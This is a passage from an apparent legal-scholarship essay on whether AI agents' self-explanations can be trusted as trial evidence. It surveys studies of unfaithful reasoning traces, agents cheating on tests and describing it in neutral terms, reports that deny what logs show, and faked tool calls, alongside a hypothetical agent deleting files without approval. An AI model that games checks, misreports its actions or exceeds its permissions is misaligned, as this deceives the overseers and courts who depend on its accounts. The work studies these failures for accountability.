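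Cuadros and Maiga contrast the unprompted message with the answers to structured questions, and recommend structured questioning for investigations. That seems sensible for getting facts the agent would otherwise leave out. But the agent had already admitted acting without approval when it wrote the technical version, so it did not learn this from the questions. Its account varied with the listener and the request, and an agent asked to analyse its failings will describe failings.

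The questions may also have influenced the theory, or the other way round. The agent blamed a "critical weighting error", and the paper calls the failure a "directive weighting error". The two men treat the agent's answers as generated narrative and base their factual claims on logs. They also disclose that Cuadros built the system and took part in the incident. A less careful investigator could easily present such an answer as confirming a theory that the question already contained.

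### What tests of reasoning traces show

Researchers can measure faithfulness only if they know what influenced the model, so they usually introduce the influence themselves. They give a model a multiple-choice question, then repeat it with a hint that points to a particular answer. If the model switches to that answer, the hint probably caused the change. The researchers then check the reasoning trace for any acknowledgment of the hint.

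Chen and colleagues at Anthropic ran the best-known version of the hint experiment in 2025, using six kinds of hint. Young (2026) reports in *Lie to Me* that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged hints that had changed its answer only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 39% of the time. Reasoning traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so a juror might mistake their length and detail for signs of care.

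Young repeated the test on twelve models that anyone can download and run. He used 498 questions, and every hint pointed to a wrong answer. Models changed their answer to match the hint in 10,276 cases, and the trace acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. This rate ranged from 39.7% to 89.9% across models, with no clear relation to model size.

Models also acknowledged some kinds of hint more often than others. They acknowledged 79.4% of hints said to come from unauthorised access to the answer key, 53.9% of those citing a Stanford professor's opinion, and 35.5% of those saying the model itself had previously chosen the answer. Traces were therefore least informative about the ordinary pressure to agree with someone or to remain consistent. An office agent that defers to its manager's apparent wishes is under similar pressure.

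These percentages depend heavily on what counts as an acknowledgement. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8% in this study and 39% in Anthropic's, a difference Young explains by more explicit hints, possible changes to the model and a broader definition. His two scoring methods also disagreed. For the professor hint, a method that first searched for telltale phrases gave 97.3%, while a language model that was asked whether the reasoning depended on the hint gave 53.9%. A trace can mention the professor and then attribute the answer to something else. Jurors reading such a trace would see the hint mentioned without learning that it had influenced the answer.

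A keyword search found references to the hint in about 87.5% of traces but only 28.6% of final answers. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Young's interpretation that the models suppress what they know may be too strong, because the models were asked only for an answer, and leaving something out of a short answer is different from denying it when asked. The gap is still a good reason for a court to obtain the trace as well as the reply the user saw.

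Traces can still be valuable evidence. Young cites an argument by Baker and colleagues that a trace can help people detect bad behaviour even if it does not mirror the computation behind it. If a trace contains an explicit plan to cheat and the model then cheats, the trace is hard to dismiss. A trace that gives an innocent explanation deserves less weight, because a model that left out the real influence could have produced the same text.

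### What agents report after the work

Hint tests use exam questions, whereas an incident usually involves a long series of actions. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) covers 5,851 sessions in which software developers had AI agents work on their code. It compares each agent's stated plan and final report with the log of what the agent did.

The reports mentioned about one action in eleven. Most of that is unavoidable, since a typical session had 59 actions and a typical report made four claims. The more interesting result concerns which sequence of events a report followed when the agent had departed from its plan. The two researchers reduced the plan P, the log L and the report R to sequences of broad action types, such as reading, writing and running commands. They then calculated

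C(R, X) = LCS(R, X) / |R|

Rep = C(R, P) − C(R, L)

where LCS is the length of the longest series of steps that two sequences share in the same order, and |R| is the number of steps in the report. A positive score means that the report resembles the plan more than it resembles what happened.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent planned to read the folder, write copies to an archive and run a delete command, but skipped the copying. If its report describes all three steps, the bakery's lawyers would read about an archive that never existed. The report would match the plan completely but match the log on only two of the three steps, for a score of one third.

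Across the sessions with all three records, the median score was zero, so reports did not generally favour the plan. But the score rose as agents departed further from their plans, with a correlation of 0.55, and sequence length did not explain this. Because a plan normally has a purpose and a sensible order, and actual work includes false starts, a report that drifts toward the plan will tend to make a better story than an accurate one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich do not claim that agents intend this drift, and their measure is coarse because a report with about four claims can produce only a few scores.

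An action in the log supported only 36 of the 99 claims checked by hand. One unsupported claim was that all tests had passed, when none had run. Another was that the agent had sent changes to a shared server, when it had not sent any. The 99 came from the claims that simple matching rules could not resolve, so a higher proportion of all claims probably has support.

Two experiments from October 2026 examined reports of misconduct or danger. *Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) tested agents in workspaces that contained planted code, which ran in 62 trials. The agents expressed awareness of a risk at some point in 46 of these, but only 13 final reports mentioned the security problem. Some of those reports denied that the code had run, although independent logs showed that it had.

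In *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026), agents faced a test that contradicted the specification for their work, and some cheated to pass it. In about a third of the cheating episodes, the agent described its approach in its reasoning as a hack, cheating, or something similar. Agents' accounts to users varied widely by model. Many partial disclosures used a neutral phrase such as "compatibility value" for the special case the agent had added, without admitting that it broke the specification. Such a phrase would be consistent with the log but would still mislead a juror, who would need an expert to explain it.

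Two recent models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5, never cheated in that experiment and told the user about the contradiction in 238 of 240 episodes. Because they had no misconduct to report, this result does not show how they would describe a breach of their own.

### Checks against independent records

An investigator can test much of an AI agent's account of itself if something other than the agent recorded its actions. Vispute and Kadam (2026) propose such a system in *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents*. At each step, the agent writes down why it chose an action, what it concluded from the result and how that changed its plan. Separate programs log its tool calls, commands and file changes, and the agent can read these logs but not alter them. Afterwards, another program compares what the agent wrote with the logs and calculates how well they match.

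In one example, an agent reports searching the Montreal region when its request was for Ashburn. Comparing the report with the agent's actual requests catches that error whatever the agent believed, and can also find actions that the agent left out or invented.

Independence matters because an agent may be able to interfere with its own transcript. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* cites a 2026 investigation by Wijk and colleagues in which about 7% of transcripts contained faked tool calls. In the experiment with planted code, some agents deleted or overwrote the file the code had left behind, but the separate file-system logs preserved the evidence.

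The agent's reason remains unchecked. Vispute and Kadam acknowledge this and illustrate it with two imaginary investigations of a database failure. In one, the agent checks a network component because it is working through every layer in order. In the other, it checks the same component because it recognised a code in the error message. The tool calls are identical, so comparing actions could not reveal that an agent had given the wrong reason. Across many runs, investigators could at least see whether agents that state a purpose then act consistently with it. Like a rerun, that would reveal more about how the system usually behaves than about one decision.

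Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, instead generate an explanation from the agent's log and require each supported statement to cite a log entry. If the agent treats part of its task as complete without evidence in the log, the explanation must state that the evidence is missing. On 32 hand-annotated runs, the method's structured reports did much better than reports from a model told to fill in the same form. For one type of agent, the average score was 0.90 against 0.08 under a strict marking scheme that the researchers designed. For another agent, the method scored only 0.64.

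A reference to the log does not prove a motive either. Vineis and colleagues separate evidence returned by outside tools from evidence the agent supplied, which includes its written reflections. A statement about the agent's purpose could therefore cite the log correctly and still rest entirely on what the agent wrote about itself. A lawyer who shows jurors log references should have to say which kind of evidence each one cites.

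Checking the reason an agent gives requires an experiment. At Cincinnati, for example, someone could rerun the episode with and without the article, keeping everything else the same. If the agent installed the tool equally often either way, that would cast doubt on its claim that the article had persuaded it.

### Whether people find these accounts convincing

In *Tell Me a Story! Narrative-Driven XAI with Large Language Models*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) used the language model GPT-4 to turn technical explanations of other models' predictions into short narratives. In one survey, 66 members of the public read narratives about predictions, such as whether a student would fail mathematics, and called them convincing interpretations 93.2% of the time. Data scientists, who also saw the underlying numbers, did so 77.8% of the time.

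Another survey comes closer to separating persuasion from faithfulness. It used pictures that an image classifier had mislabelled, including a lighthouse it labelled a missile. The 82 participants wrote their own explanations of the mistakes and then compared them with GPT-4's. Some of GPT-4's explanations drew on a test that blurred parts of the picture to find which part had changed the label. Participants rated these at least as convincing as their own in 75.4% of cases. When GPT-4 had no access to the test, the figure was still 66.8%.

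About two thirds of the time, people thought an explanation was at least as good as theirs even though its author had no information about what had driven the classifier's decision. For the lighthouse, the uninformed explanation for the error was the building's long shape against the sky. The informed explanation was that a cloud might resemble the trail of a missile. The blurring test had shown only that the cloud mattered. GPT-4 supplied the resemblance to a trail, much as jurors in the Johnson study supplied motives.

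The narratives did help people understand the predictions. In another survey, about loan applications, 83.8% chose the right summary of a decision after reading a narrative, against 33.8% after seeing a chart. But one published narrative places a loan applicant in "their own house" although the data list him as renting. Five data scientists complained that the stories made assumptions that might be wrong, and one described the stories as "postulating beyond the facts".

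This evidence is old by AI standards, and current models write better. The participants also had no reason to be suspicious, since they were explaining harmless errors for a small payment and nobody was arguing that the narrative was false. Jurors seem likely to respond favourably to a fluent explanation at first, but the survey figures don't show how many would still believe it at the end of a trial.

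Jurors might instead discount an explanation because it came from an AI system. The nearest evidence is from Japan, where citizens sit with professional judges and help decide sentences. In *Judges versus artificial intelligence in juror decision-making in criminal trials* (Watamura, Liu and Ioku, 2025), participants read murder cases in which a judge and an AI made opposite recommendations, one for prison and one for a suspended sentence. They then chose a point on a scale from 1 (suspended sentence) to 8 (prison). The study also varied whether the defendant had a sympathetic reason, such as years of domestic violence by the victim.

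The sympathetic reason lowered the average from 5.20 to 3.43 in the first experiment and from 5.98 to 3.64 in the second. Which adviser had recommended prison made no significant difference. Xie (2026), in *Legal Evidence–Authority Dissociation in juror judgment*, reanalysed the data to check whether these null results could have missed an effect. In the first experiment, any effect was smaller than a conventional threshold for a small one. The second experiment could not rule out a slightly larger effect.

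The result fits the story model, because the facts that changed the story affected the sentence and the label on the advice did not. It does not support the idea that jurors automatically distrust AI, but it does not show that they trust it either. The two advisers always disagreed, so participants who ignored both would have produced the same result as participants who gave them equal weight. The main analysis also excluded about half of the original respondents, who had failed an attention check. Finally, jurors may well be more suspicious of the agent in the deleted-files case, which would be explaining damage it had caused itself, than of an AI that recommends a sentence as an outside adviser.

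### What cross-examination can expose

A trial has safeguards that these surveys lacked. The other side can show the jury the logs, call its own expert and point out contradictions. Jurors should then no longer find a false account convincing.

This reply is largely right for statements about actions. A lawyer with the Cincinnati records could read out the sentence about a failed installation and then show the jury 107 new components, and the account would fail on consistency. But this is possible only if someone kept independent records and the lawyer obtained them.

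A false reason is much harder to expose. If a person gives two accounts of her motives, a lawyer can ask her which was the lie and let the jury watch her answer. If he questions the agent again, he only gets another generated account, which may depend on how he phrased the question. Consistency is also weak evidence that the reason is true. If the agent gives the same reason on Monday as in Friday's trace, the trace may have been in its context. If it gives that reason in 190 out of 200 further tests, it could be giving the same wrong reason each time.

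An expert can warn jurors that such accounts are often unfaithful, but the other side can easily use general figures to support its own case. If she tells them that the models in Young's study failed to acknowledge the hint in 30% of cases, the other side will reply that they acknowledged it in 70%, and that those were different models answering exam questions. Neither figure shows whether this agent gave its real reason for this deletion.

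She would do better to test the agent itself by running it repeatedly with and without the old note about finished customers. If it deleted the whole folder nearly every time with the note and hardly ever without it, yet never mentioned the note in its explanations, that would be strong evidence that the explanations leave out an important cause. She could run this test only if the note had survived, someone had thought of it as a possible cause, and her client could pay for access to the right version of the model.

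There is some evidence that jurors can misremember false information as trial evidence without changing their judgment. In a study that Xie reanalysed, 275 mock jurors discussed a sexual assault case with two computer-controlled jurors who introduced false details. Participants who received details favouring the prosecution wrongly remembered 27% of them as trial evidence, compared with 13% for details favouring the defence. Their ratings of guilt and of the complainant's credibility did not differ significantly. But these were details such as how long two people had known each other. An AI system's account of itself offers a motive, which matters more to a story, so it could affect the verdict more.

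Attacks on credibility may work better in some trials than in others. In Pennington and Hastie's 1992 experiments, the effect of credibility evidence depended on how easily jurors could construct a story. None of the experiments on AI accounts has shown mock jurors an agent's explanation of its own conduct and then had a lawyer challenge it.

The story model predicts that a challenge to the agent's explanation should work best when it gives jurors another explanation. If a lawyer says only that the agent's explanation is unreliable, the deletion remains unexplained, and some jurors will probably keep the agent's reason because they have nothing to replace it with. A lawyer who can say that the agent deleted the folder because of a note the firm had forgotten to remove gives jurors a different cause and someone to blame.

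## Uniqueness: when several explanations fit the same record

When a lawyer answers the agent's explanation with a different one, the jury has two stories to consider. The story model predicts that if both are coherent, jurors will be less confident in each. In a civil case this should hurt the claimant more, because a juror who can't choose between the stories hasn't found the claimant's more likely than not.

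Pennington and Hastie's order experiment gave only uneven support to the prediction about confidence. The prediction matters for AI because several explanations usually fit an incident involving an agent, and better logs may not narrow them to one.

### Why one record supports several explanations

An agent can receive the same request twice and do different things. Gruber and Hilgert found that when someone asked OpenClaw for a reminder, it might create a scheduled job or edit a file of tasks that it checks periodically, depending on the other text the model received. They identify three sources of variation: the model chooses its words partly at random, the software assembles a slightly different context each time as notes and files change, and outside services don't always return the same response. Settings files and folder layouts were the same on every run, but the reasoning traces,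 the choice of tools and the agent's notes varied. A lawyer would use these varying records to show why the agent acted.

They conclude that even a complete reconstruction of the inputs "cannot guarantee a unique explanation" of an agent's behaviour. Suppose the same inputs lead the bookkeeping agent to delete the bakery's folder on one run and archive it on the next. The inputs then can't explain why it deleted the folder on Friday instead of archiving it, and the supplier can truthfully say that chance played a part.

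Lowering a setting called temperature reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it. *Belief-State Engine* (2026) notes that commercial models can give different outputs for identical inputs even at temperature zero. The provider may process requests in different batches, update the model without announcing it, or replace the low-level code that does the calculations. Researchers can limit the problem by running comparisons on the same day and fixing the model version where the provider allows it. The bakery's engineer, working months later, may be testing a different model from the one that deleted the receipts.

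Software developers have the same trouble with failed tests. According to *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026), they may be unable to tell whether a failure comes from a defect, chance, a condition in the environment, or some mixture. In court, a defect would implicate the supplier, and a condition in the environment might implicate the firm. Chance would implicate nobody, unless the bakery can argue that an agent is defective if it sometimes deletes originals.

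The variation is sometimes small. *Validating Formal Specifications with LLM-generated Test Cases* (2025) ran GPT-5 three times on the same 43 requirements, and its success rate was close to 96% each time. But for ten of the requirements, the number of valid test cases changed from run to run. Individual results can therefore vary even when the overall rate is steady, and a court usually has to decide about an individual result.

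Attribution methods also produce rival explanations. *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022) reports interviews with data scientists and a comparison of leading methods. The methods often explained the same prediction differently, and the data scientists had no principled way to decide which one to believe.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites tests of six methods on four benchmarks. The median rank correlations were below 0.5 for methods that people widely treat as interchangeable. A correlation of 1 means that two methods rank the inputs in the same order of importance, and 0 means that their rankings are unrelated. The paper argues that many of these disagreements are not contradictions, because the methods measure different things.

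One difference is the baseline, the input that the analyst treats as neutral. For a simple model that multiplies each input by a weight and adds up the results, an input's contribution is

weight × (actual value − baseline value).

If a loan applicant earns £30,000, income contributes a lot when measured against a baseline of zero, but nothing against a baseline of £30,000. *Toward Understanding the Disagreement Problem in Neural Network Feature Attribution* (2024) reports that changing the baseline can also make a relevant feature irrelevant in neural networks, which are more complicated. Two honest experts could therefore give the jury different answers about which words in the manager's message most influenced the agent. Jurors would probably hear a contradiction, even though both experts could be right about the question each had asked.

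Explanations can also differ over where the cause lies. In the deleted-files case:

- The manager's message was vague.
- Training had made the model more inclined to finish a task than to ask about it.
- The supplier's software ran the delete command without asking for confirmation.
- The firm had given the agent permission to delete originals.

All four explanations can be true, although the firm, the supplier and the model's developer would each emphasise a different one. Jurors may still treat them as competing. Shengelia and Lagnado (2021), in *Are Jurors Intuitive Statisticians?*, consider this zero-sum reasoning, in which people treat evidence for one cause as evidence against another even if both could have contributed.

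Some explanations exclude each other, which creates a problem for a judge who has to make findings of fact. Suppose a judge sees a 45% chance that the agent never registered the original receipts, a 35% chance that it registered them but took "old" to cover everything, and a 20% chance that it named the wrong folder by mistake. Hunt and Mostyn (2019) argue that when every explanation is below 50%, the judge cannot find any of them proved on the balance of probabilities, which is the English name for the civil standard. Under the rival theory of relative plausibility, the judge could adopt the best of the stories offered. The bakery might not need a finding about which one happened if the first two explanations would both make the supplier liable, because their combined probability is 80%.

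### Calculating whether the message caused the deletion

Reruns can quantify a causal claim. Suppose the engineer's results are less clear-cut than in the earlier example. She gives the agent the manager's actual message 100 times, and it deletes the folder in 60 runs. She then runs it 100 times without any message, and it still deletes the folder before Monday in 20 runs because it also tidies the drive on a schedule.

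Let p₁ be the deletion rate with the message and p₀ the rate in the comparison. The excess fraction is the share of deletions with the message that goes beyond what the comparison would lead us to expect:

(p₁ − p₀) / p₁ = (0.60 − 0.20) / 0.60 = 0.67

About 20 of the 60 deletions would have happened without the message, and the message caused the other 40. On this calculation, the message more likely than not caused Friday's deletion.

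The firm objects that nobody has accused the manager of sending a message. The accusation is that she sent a vague one, so the fair comparison is with a neutral message, such as "Please deal with the Hartley's files before Monday." The engineer tries that wording, and the agent deletes the folder in 35 of 100 runs. Now the fraction is

(0.60 − 0.35) / 0.60 = 0.42

which is below the line. The agent and its behaviour on Friday are the same in both calculations.

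Epidemiologists use the same arithmetic to ask whether exposure to a chemical caused a particular person's illness. They often work with the relative risk, p₁ divided by p₀. The excess fraction exceeds one half when the relative risk exceeds two. Here the relative risks are 3 and about 1.7. *Causality and Association* (2007) discusses whether courts can equate the balance of probabilities with a relative risk above two, and warns that a raised risk may still not establish legal causation.

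The excess fraction equals the probability that the message caused the deletion only under three assumptions:

- Friday's run was a typical member of the group the engineer reran, with the same model, notes, files and settings.
- The two sets of reruns differed only in the message.
- The message never prevented a deletion, so every run that would delete the folder without it would also delete the folder with it.

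The third assumption could easily be wrong. A message about the bakery might make the agent look inside the folder, notice the originals and stop, when without the message its scheduled tidying would have deleted them. If that happens in some runs, fewer than 20 of the 60 deletions would have happened anyway, and the true probability is higher than 0.67. So if only the first two assumptions hold, the excess fraction is a minimum for the true probability.

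This matters here because the agent makes random choices. To say that a particular run "would have deleted the folder anyway", we have to imagine the same run with a different message, and it isn't clear what random choices the agent would then make. One option is to treat them as independent of the real ones. Then 20% of the 60 deletions, or 12, would have happened anyway, and the probability that the message was necessary rises to 48/60, or 0.80. With the neutral message as the comparison, it rises from 0.42 to 0.65, back above the line. Rerunning the agent can't show which treatment is right, since nobody can observe one run both with and without the message.

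| | Compared with no message | Compared with a neutral message |
|---|---|---|
| Deletions in the comparison | 20 of 100 | 35 of 100 |
| Excess fraction | 0.67 | 0.42 |
| Approximate 95% range for that fraction | 0.49 to 0.78 | 0.20 to 0.57 |
| Probability if the random choices are independent | 0.80 | 0.65 |

The 95% ranges reflect the limited number of runs, and both include one half. *Causality and Association* considers a stricter test that uses the lower end of the range, and even the first result narrowly fails it. With 1,000 runs in each set and the same rates, the first range would narrow to between 0.62 and 0.71, entirely above one half. An engineer can usually add runs more easily than an epidemiologist can enlarge a study, but could not determine from any number of extra runs which comparison to use.

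That choice depends on what the bakery claims somebody did wrong. If it blames the manager's wording, the engineer should use a clearer message for comparison. If it blames the supplier for not requiring confirmation, the engineer should keep the message and add a confirmation step. The two sides could also disagree about which wording is neutral, because "Please tidy the Hartley's folder" might give a different rate from "Please deal with the Hartley's files", and each side would pick the wording that suited it.

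The stakes of that choice are high. *Liability for Possible Wrongs* criticises how courts can treat two nearly identical cases completely differently when the probability of causation is just above 50% in one but not the other.

A second experiment shows why a fraction above one half doesn't rule out other causes. If the engineer keeps the original message but removes the old note about finished customers, and deletions fall from 60 to 24, the excess fraction for the note is 0.60. The message's fraction is 0.67, and the two add up to more than one because many of the deletions needed both the message and the note. The manager's lawyer can therefore prove that the note was probably a cause without showing that the message wasn't one.

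### Whether jurors accept a rate as an account of what happened

The psychologist Gary Wells tested reactions to this kind of evidence in 1992. His mock jurors read about a Mrs Prob, who was suing the Blue Bus Company because a bus had run over her dog. She was colour-blind, so she could not tell whether the bus belonged to Blue or Grey, the only two companies that used the road. One group learned that Blue ran 80% of the buses on that road. Another learned that an attendant at a nearby weigh station had logged a blue bus shortly before the accident, and that his entries were right 80% of the time. Both groups put the probability that a blue bus was responsible at about 80%, but only 8.2% of the first group found the company liable, compared with 67.1% of the second.

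*평결 판단에서 웰스효과의 확인과 평결 오류 위험성 지각의 영향* (Seok and Kim, 2013), a Korean replication, describes two other versions that Wells tested, both based on tyre tracks. In the first, an official testified that the tracks at the scene matched 80% of Blue's buses and 20% of Grey's. In the second, he testified that his matching technique was 80% accurate and had led him to believe that a blue bus killed the dog. Both groups of jurors put the probability that a blue bus killed the dog at about 70% on average, but the jurors who heard the second version were far more willing to find the company liable.

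Niedermeier, Kerr and Messé (1999), in *Jurors' Use of Naked Statistical Evidence*, repeated the comparison and added a version in which a computer rather than a person drew the conclusion. Seok and Kim replaced the dog with a student's laptop. The measure was the share of jurors who found the company liable.

| Evidence | 1992 | 1999 | 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match rates only | About 20% | 30% | 40% |
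| Official's conclusion | About 70% | 60% | 79% |
| Computer's conclusion | Not tested | 54% | Not tested |

In the two replications, every group's average probability estimate was between 73% and 78%. The Korean experiment had only 29 students left after the researchers excluded those who had misunderstood the standard of proof, but its result agrees with the earlier ones.

This is hard to reconcile with the idea that jurors estimate a probability and compare it with a threshold, and it complicates the prediction about uniqueness. The possibility that a grey bus did it made jurors less willing to act on their estimate, even though it didn't lower the estimate. An engineer could therefore persuade every juror that the message probably caused the deletion and still lose the case.

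Wells thought jurors were influenced only by evidence that would be false if the event had happened differently. The attendant's entry is false if the bus was grey, but Blue runs 80% of the buses whichever bus hit the dog. If Wells was right, reruns are unlikely to influence jurors, because the agent deleted the folder in 60 of 100 tests whatever caused Friday's deletion. Niedermeier and colleagues doubted that jurors follow such intricate reasoning, and their results did not support Wells's explanation.

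They found the most consistent support for a simpler explanation, that jurors hesitate when they can easily imagine the defendant being innocent. In one experiment, the tracks fully matched eight of Blue's ten buses and two of Grey's, so jurors could readily picture one of those two grey buses hitting the dog. Only 25% found Blue liable. When the tracks were an 80% match for one blue bus and a 20% match for one grey bus, 47% found Blue liable. Ease of imagining explained only part of the difference in verdicts, so something else was probably involved.

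*The Cognitive Psychology of Circumstantial Evidence* (Heller, 2006) applies the same idea to criminal trials. It argues that jurors undervalue circumstantial evidence such as DNA, and overvalue confessions and eyewitnesses, because circumstantial evidence leaves more room to imagine an innocent explanation. An agent's self-account resembles a confession because a statement like "I took 'old files' to mean everything in the folder" leaves little to imagine. The engineer's results leave more, since they include 20 deletions without any message, each of which allows a small rival explanation.

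Other explanations concern fairness and inference. In *Disjunction Between Probability and Verdict in Juror Decision Making*, Arkes, Shoots-Reinhard and Mayes (2012) found that jurors who thought it unfair to blame the company without proof that its bus had hit the dog were more likely to decide in its favour. In *Seeing is Believing*, Zamir, Ritov and Teichman (2014) found that people were still reluctant to impose liability on indirect evidence even when four experiments controlled for its perceived probability and statistical form, a reluctance they call an anti-inference bias. If they are right, presenting the reruns without percentages would not fully solve the engineer's problem.

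The consequences of a wrong verdict also matter. In Seok and Kim's second experiment, all the jurors saw only match rates. When the laptop was cheap and a wrong verdict would do the company little harm, 90% found it liable. When the laptop was expensive and a wrong verdict would badly damage the company, 57% did. Both figures are higher than the 40% in the first experiment, but the researchers had also explained the standard of proof more carefully this time, which they acknowledge could have pushed people towards liability. A judge who explained clearly what "more likely than not" means might therefore weaken the effect, though this experiment wasn't designed to test that.

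Instinct alone may not explain the reluctance. In *The Effects of Low versus High Cognitive Load on Judgments of Probability*, Tripp (2010) had 152 students remember a sequence of two or seven colours while they judged the bus case. Her results gave some support to the idea that verdicts depend on slower, more deliberate thinking, but she called for more research.

None of these studies used reruns of software. The comparison with buses is imperfect because Mrs Prob could not identify whose bus it was, whereas the log shows which agent deleted the folder. Jurors may find it easier to accept a rate when the only doubt is why a known agent acted, or they may find it harder because they are used to hearing that part of the story from a witness.

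More worryingly, jurors acted on the computer's conclusion almost as readily as on the official's, and the difference was not statistically significant. The computer was comparing tyre tracks rather than explaining its own conduct, but the result suggests that a confident statement from a machine could persuade jurors more than careful measurements of what the machine usually does.

Courts have been reluctant too. In *Smith v. Rapid Transit*, a case about an unidentified bus, the company held the only franchise for regular buses on the street. Massachusetts's highest court said this was not enough, even if the odds somewhat favoured the claimant, because a private or chartered bus could have caused the accident. Ward (2017), in *Expert Evidence, "Naked Statistics" and Standards of Proof*, discusses the UK Supreme Court's 2011 decision in *Sienkiewicz v Greif* and sees no reason in principle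 why epidemiological evidence alone could never meet the civil standard. He thinks a judge has to believe only that causation is more likely than not, rather than that it happened, but should also consider how much evidence supports the probability. A percentage from a hundred reruns under conditions close to Friday's would count for more than the same percentage from a different version of the agent.

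### Reruns as one link in a story

Rates are most useful for addressing a specific doubt about a sequence of events that other evidence has already established. *Profiling vs. Case-specific Evidence* (2026) illustrates the difference between a general tendency and a particular event. If 74% of burglars have a previous conviction, compared with 1% of the population, a previous conviction is strong evidence that a person has committed some burglary. It is much weaker evidence that he committed the one on trial. Similarly, the engineer needs the log to connect her deletion rates to what happened on Friday.

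The log shows that the deletion came two minutes after the message, which her first calculation ignored. Suppose that with the message, the agent deletes the folder within five minutes in 55 of 100 reruns. Without it, the agent deletes the folder during the same five minutes in only 1 of 100, because the scheduled tidying happens at night. The excess fraction for a deletion in that window is (0.55 − 0.01) / 0.55, or 0.98. This leaves very little support for the story that the agent was about to delete the folder anyway.

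Jurors couldn't tell from the timing whether the vague wording made the difference, because a neutral message would also set the agent to work at once. The engineer could at least tell them that this is the question left for them to decide, which is more useful than offering a single percentage for the whole incident.

She should probably also state a conclusion, if she can defend one. The bus experiments suggest that "in my opinion, the message prompted this deletion" will affect verdicts more than the rates alone, although one later experiment by Niedermeier and colleagues found no significant difference between witnesses who stated a conclusion and those who did not. Her opinion adds no data to the reruns, so the opposing lawyer has good reason to ask which comparison she used and what she would have concluded from another.

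The defence can use reruns in the opposite way. One recording of the agent deleting the same folder after a clear instruction would give jurors a concrete picture of how the loss could have happened without the manager's mistake, so the defence doesn't need a rate above 50% or even a complete alternative account. If jurors decide by how easily they can imagine an alternative, that recording could help the manager more than the calculation that put the fraction at 0.42.

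## Fitting the story to a legal category: fault, defect and intent

Suppose the jurors in the deleted-files case agree that the agent deleted everything in the bakery's folder because it took "old files" to mean all of it. They still can't reach a verdict, because the verdict form requires them to decide whether the firm or the supplier was negligent, or whether the supplier's product was defective, not why the agent acted.

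Jurors answer questions of fault, defect and intent when they match their story to a verdict. The parts of a crime usually correspond to the parts of a story. A murder charge, for example, specifies who acted, in what state of mind and with what result. In the Johnson case, the main character in the jurors' stories was also the defendant.

An AI incident breaks that connection. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) explain in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* that an AI system is not a legal person in American tort law, the law of civil wrongs, so nobody can sue it, and it cannot bear legal fault or pay compensation. Jurors who have explained the deletion by the agent's goal therefore need another episode, usually an earlier one, in which a person or company did something wrong.

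### What the law asks about the deleted files

To prove negligence in the United States, a claimant generally has to show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it by not taking reasonable care. The claimant must also show that the breach caused actual damage, and that the connection between them is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. Foreseeability matters to several of these elements, because people only have to guard against harms they could reasonably expect.

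The bakery might argue that a careful bookkeeping firm would have kept a backup, or would not have let an agent permanently delete originals because of one chat message. The agent's stated reason is some evidence that the message caused the deletion, but it doesn't show what the firm should have expected. A juror who believed the agent completely could still find for the firm because nobody would have foreseen such a reading of "old files". A juror could also find against the firm while disbelieving the agent, on the ground that working without a backup was careless whatever made the agent delete the folder.

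Product liability law focuses on the product. In many states, a design is defective if a reasonable alternative would have reduced a foreseeable risk and the product was not reasonably safe without it. The bakery could propose a confirmation step as an alternative, or a bin that keeps deleted files for thirty days. In other states, a design is defective if the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect. For failure to warn, the bakery would have to show that the supplier gave no adequate warning of a foreseeable risk, and usually that a proper warning would have prevented the loss. American courts have not settled when software counts as a product, so the bakery might first have to establish that this software does.

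Criminal law usually requires a mental state. The Model Penal Code, which has influenced many states' laws, defines four. A person acts purposely if she wants the result and knowingly if she is practically certain of it. She acts recklessly if she consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk, and negligently if she should be aware of such a risk but is not.

Suppose tax inspectors had asked the firm for the bakery's receipts, and the manager wrote a vague message hoping the agent would destroy them. The log and the agent's explanation would be the same as before, but what happened would be a crime rather than an accident, only because of what the manager wanted.

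| Claim | What someone must prove | What the agent's reason adds |
|---|---|---|
| Negligence by the firm | The firm failed to take reasonable care, which caused a foreseeable loss | Some support for the claim that the manager's wording caused the deletion |
| Defective design | A reasonable alternative, such as a confirmation step, would have reduced a foreseeable risk | Little, because that step would guard against other mistakes too |
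| Failure to warn | The supplier gave no adequate warning, and a proper one would have prevented the loss | Nothing about what the firm knew or would have done |
| Destroying records to obstruct an inquiry | The manager wanted the receipts gone for that purpose | Nothing about her purpose |

The agent's reason is more useful when it connects to something a person knew. If the supplier's tests had shown that the agent often interprets "old files" this broadly, the agent's reason would help prove that the supplier could have foreseen the loss.

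A human clerk's reason would matter more, because a clerk can be legally at fault and the law usually holds the employer liable for it. In *Spencer v. Johnson*, a Pennsylvania case that Nguyen and colleagues cite, a jury assigned 19% of the fault to an employee and 45% to the employer. The court added the two shares, and the total of 64% put the employer over the state's 60% threshold, above which a claimant can collect the whole award from one defendant. An AI agent has no legal fault for a court to add to the supplier's.

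### What people do with the AI's share of the blame

In 2026, Nguyen and colleagues tested what happens when people blame an AI system and then learn that they can't. They recruited 199 Americans with at least a bachelor's degree through Prolific, a website for paid research, and trained them to recognise legally relevant fault. Conduct counted as fault only if a careful person would have acted differently, the harm probably would not have happened without it, and that kind of harm was foreseeable.

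Each participant judged two of four invented cases, in which a victim sued both the user of an AI system and the company that had deployed it over a loss of $100,000:

- **Fake kidnapping.** A fan imitated an influencer's voice crying for help, using one generative-AI tool and several ordinary ones. A scammer played one of his recordings to her husband, who paid without calling her. Nobody could tell whether it was the AI recording.
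- **Weight-loss plan.** A man with a kidney condition followed an AI diet plan and his friend's additional advice to fast. The fasting put him in hospital. He had ignored the plan's warning to see a doctor.
- **Leaked manuscript.** An editor uploaded a novelist's unpublished book to an AI system. The company trained the system on it, and other users were then able to retrieve long excerpts.
- **Data loss.** A restaurant owner asked an AI system to fix his slow website. The system found the server full and deleted older data without asking, most of it belonging to the neighbour who shared the server. The neighbour managed the server and had ignored two emails recommending backups.

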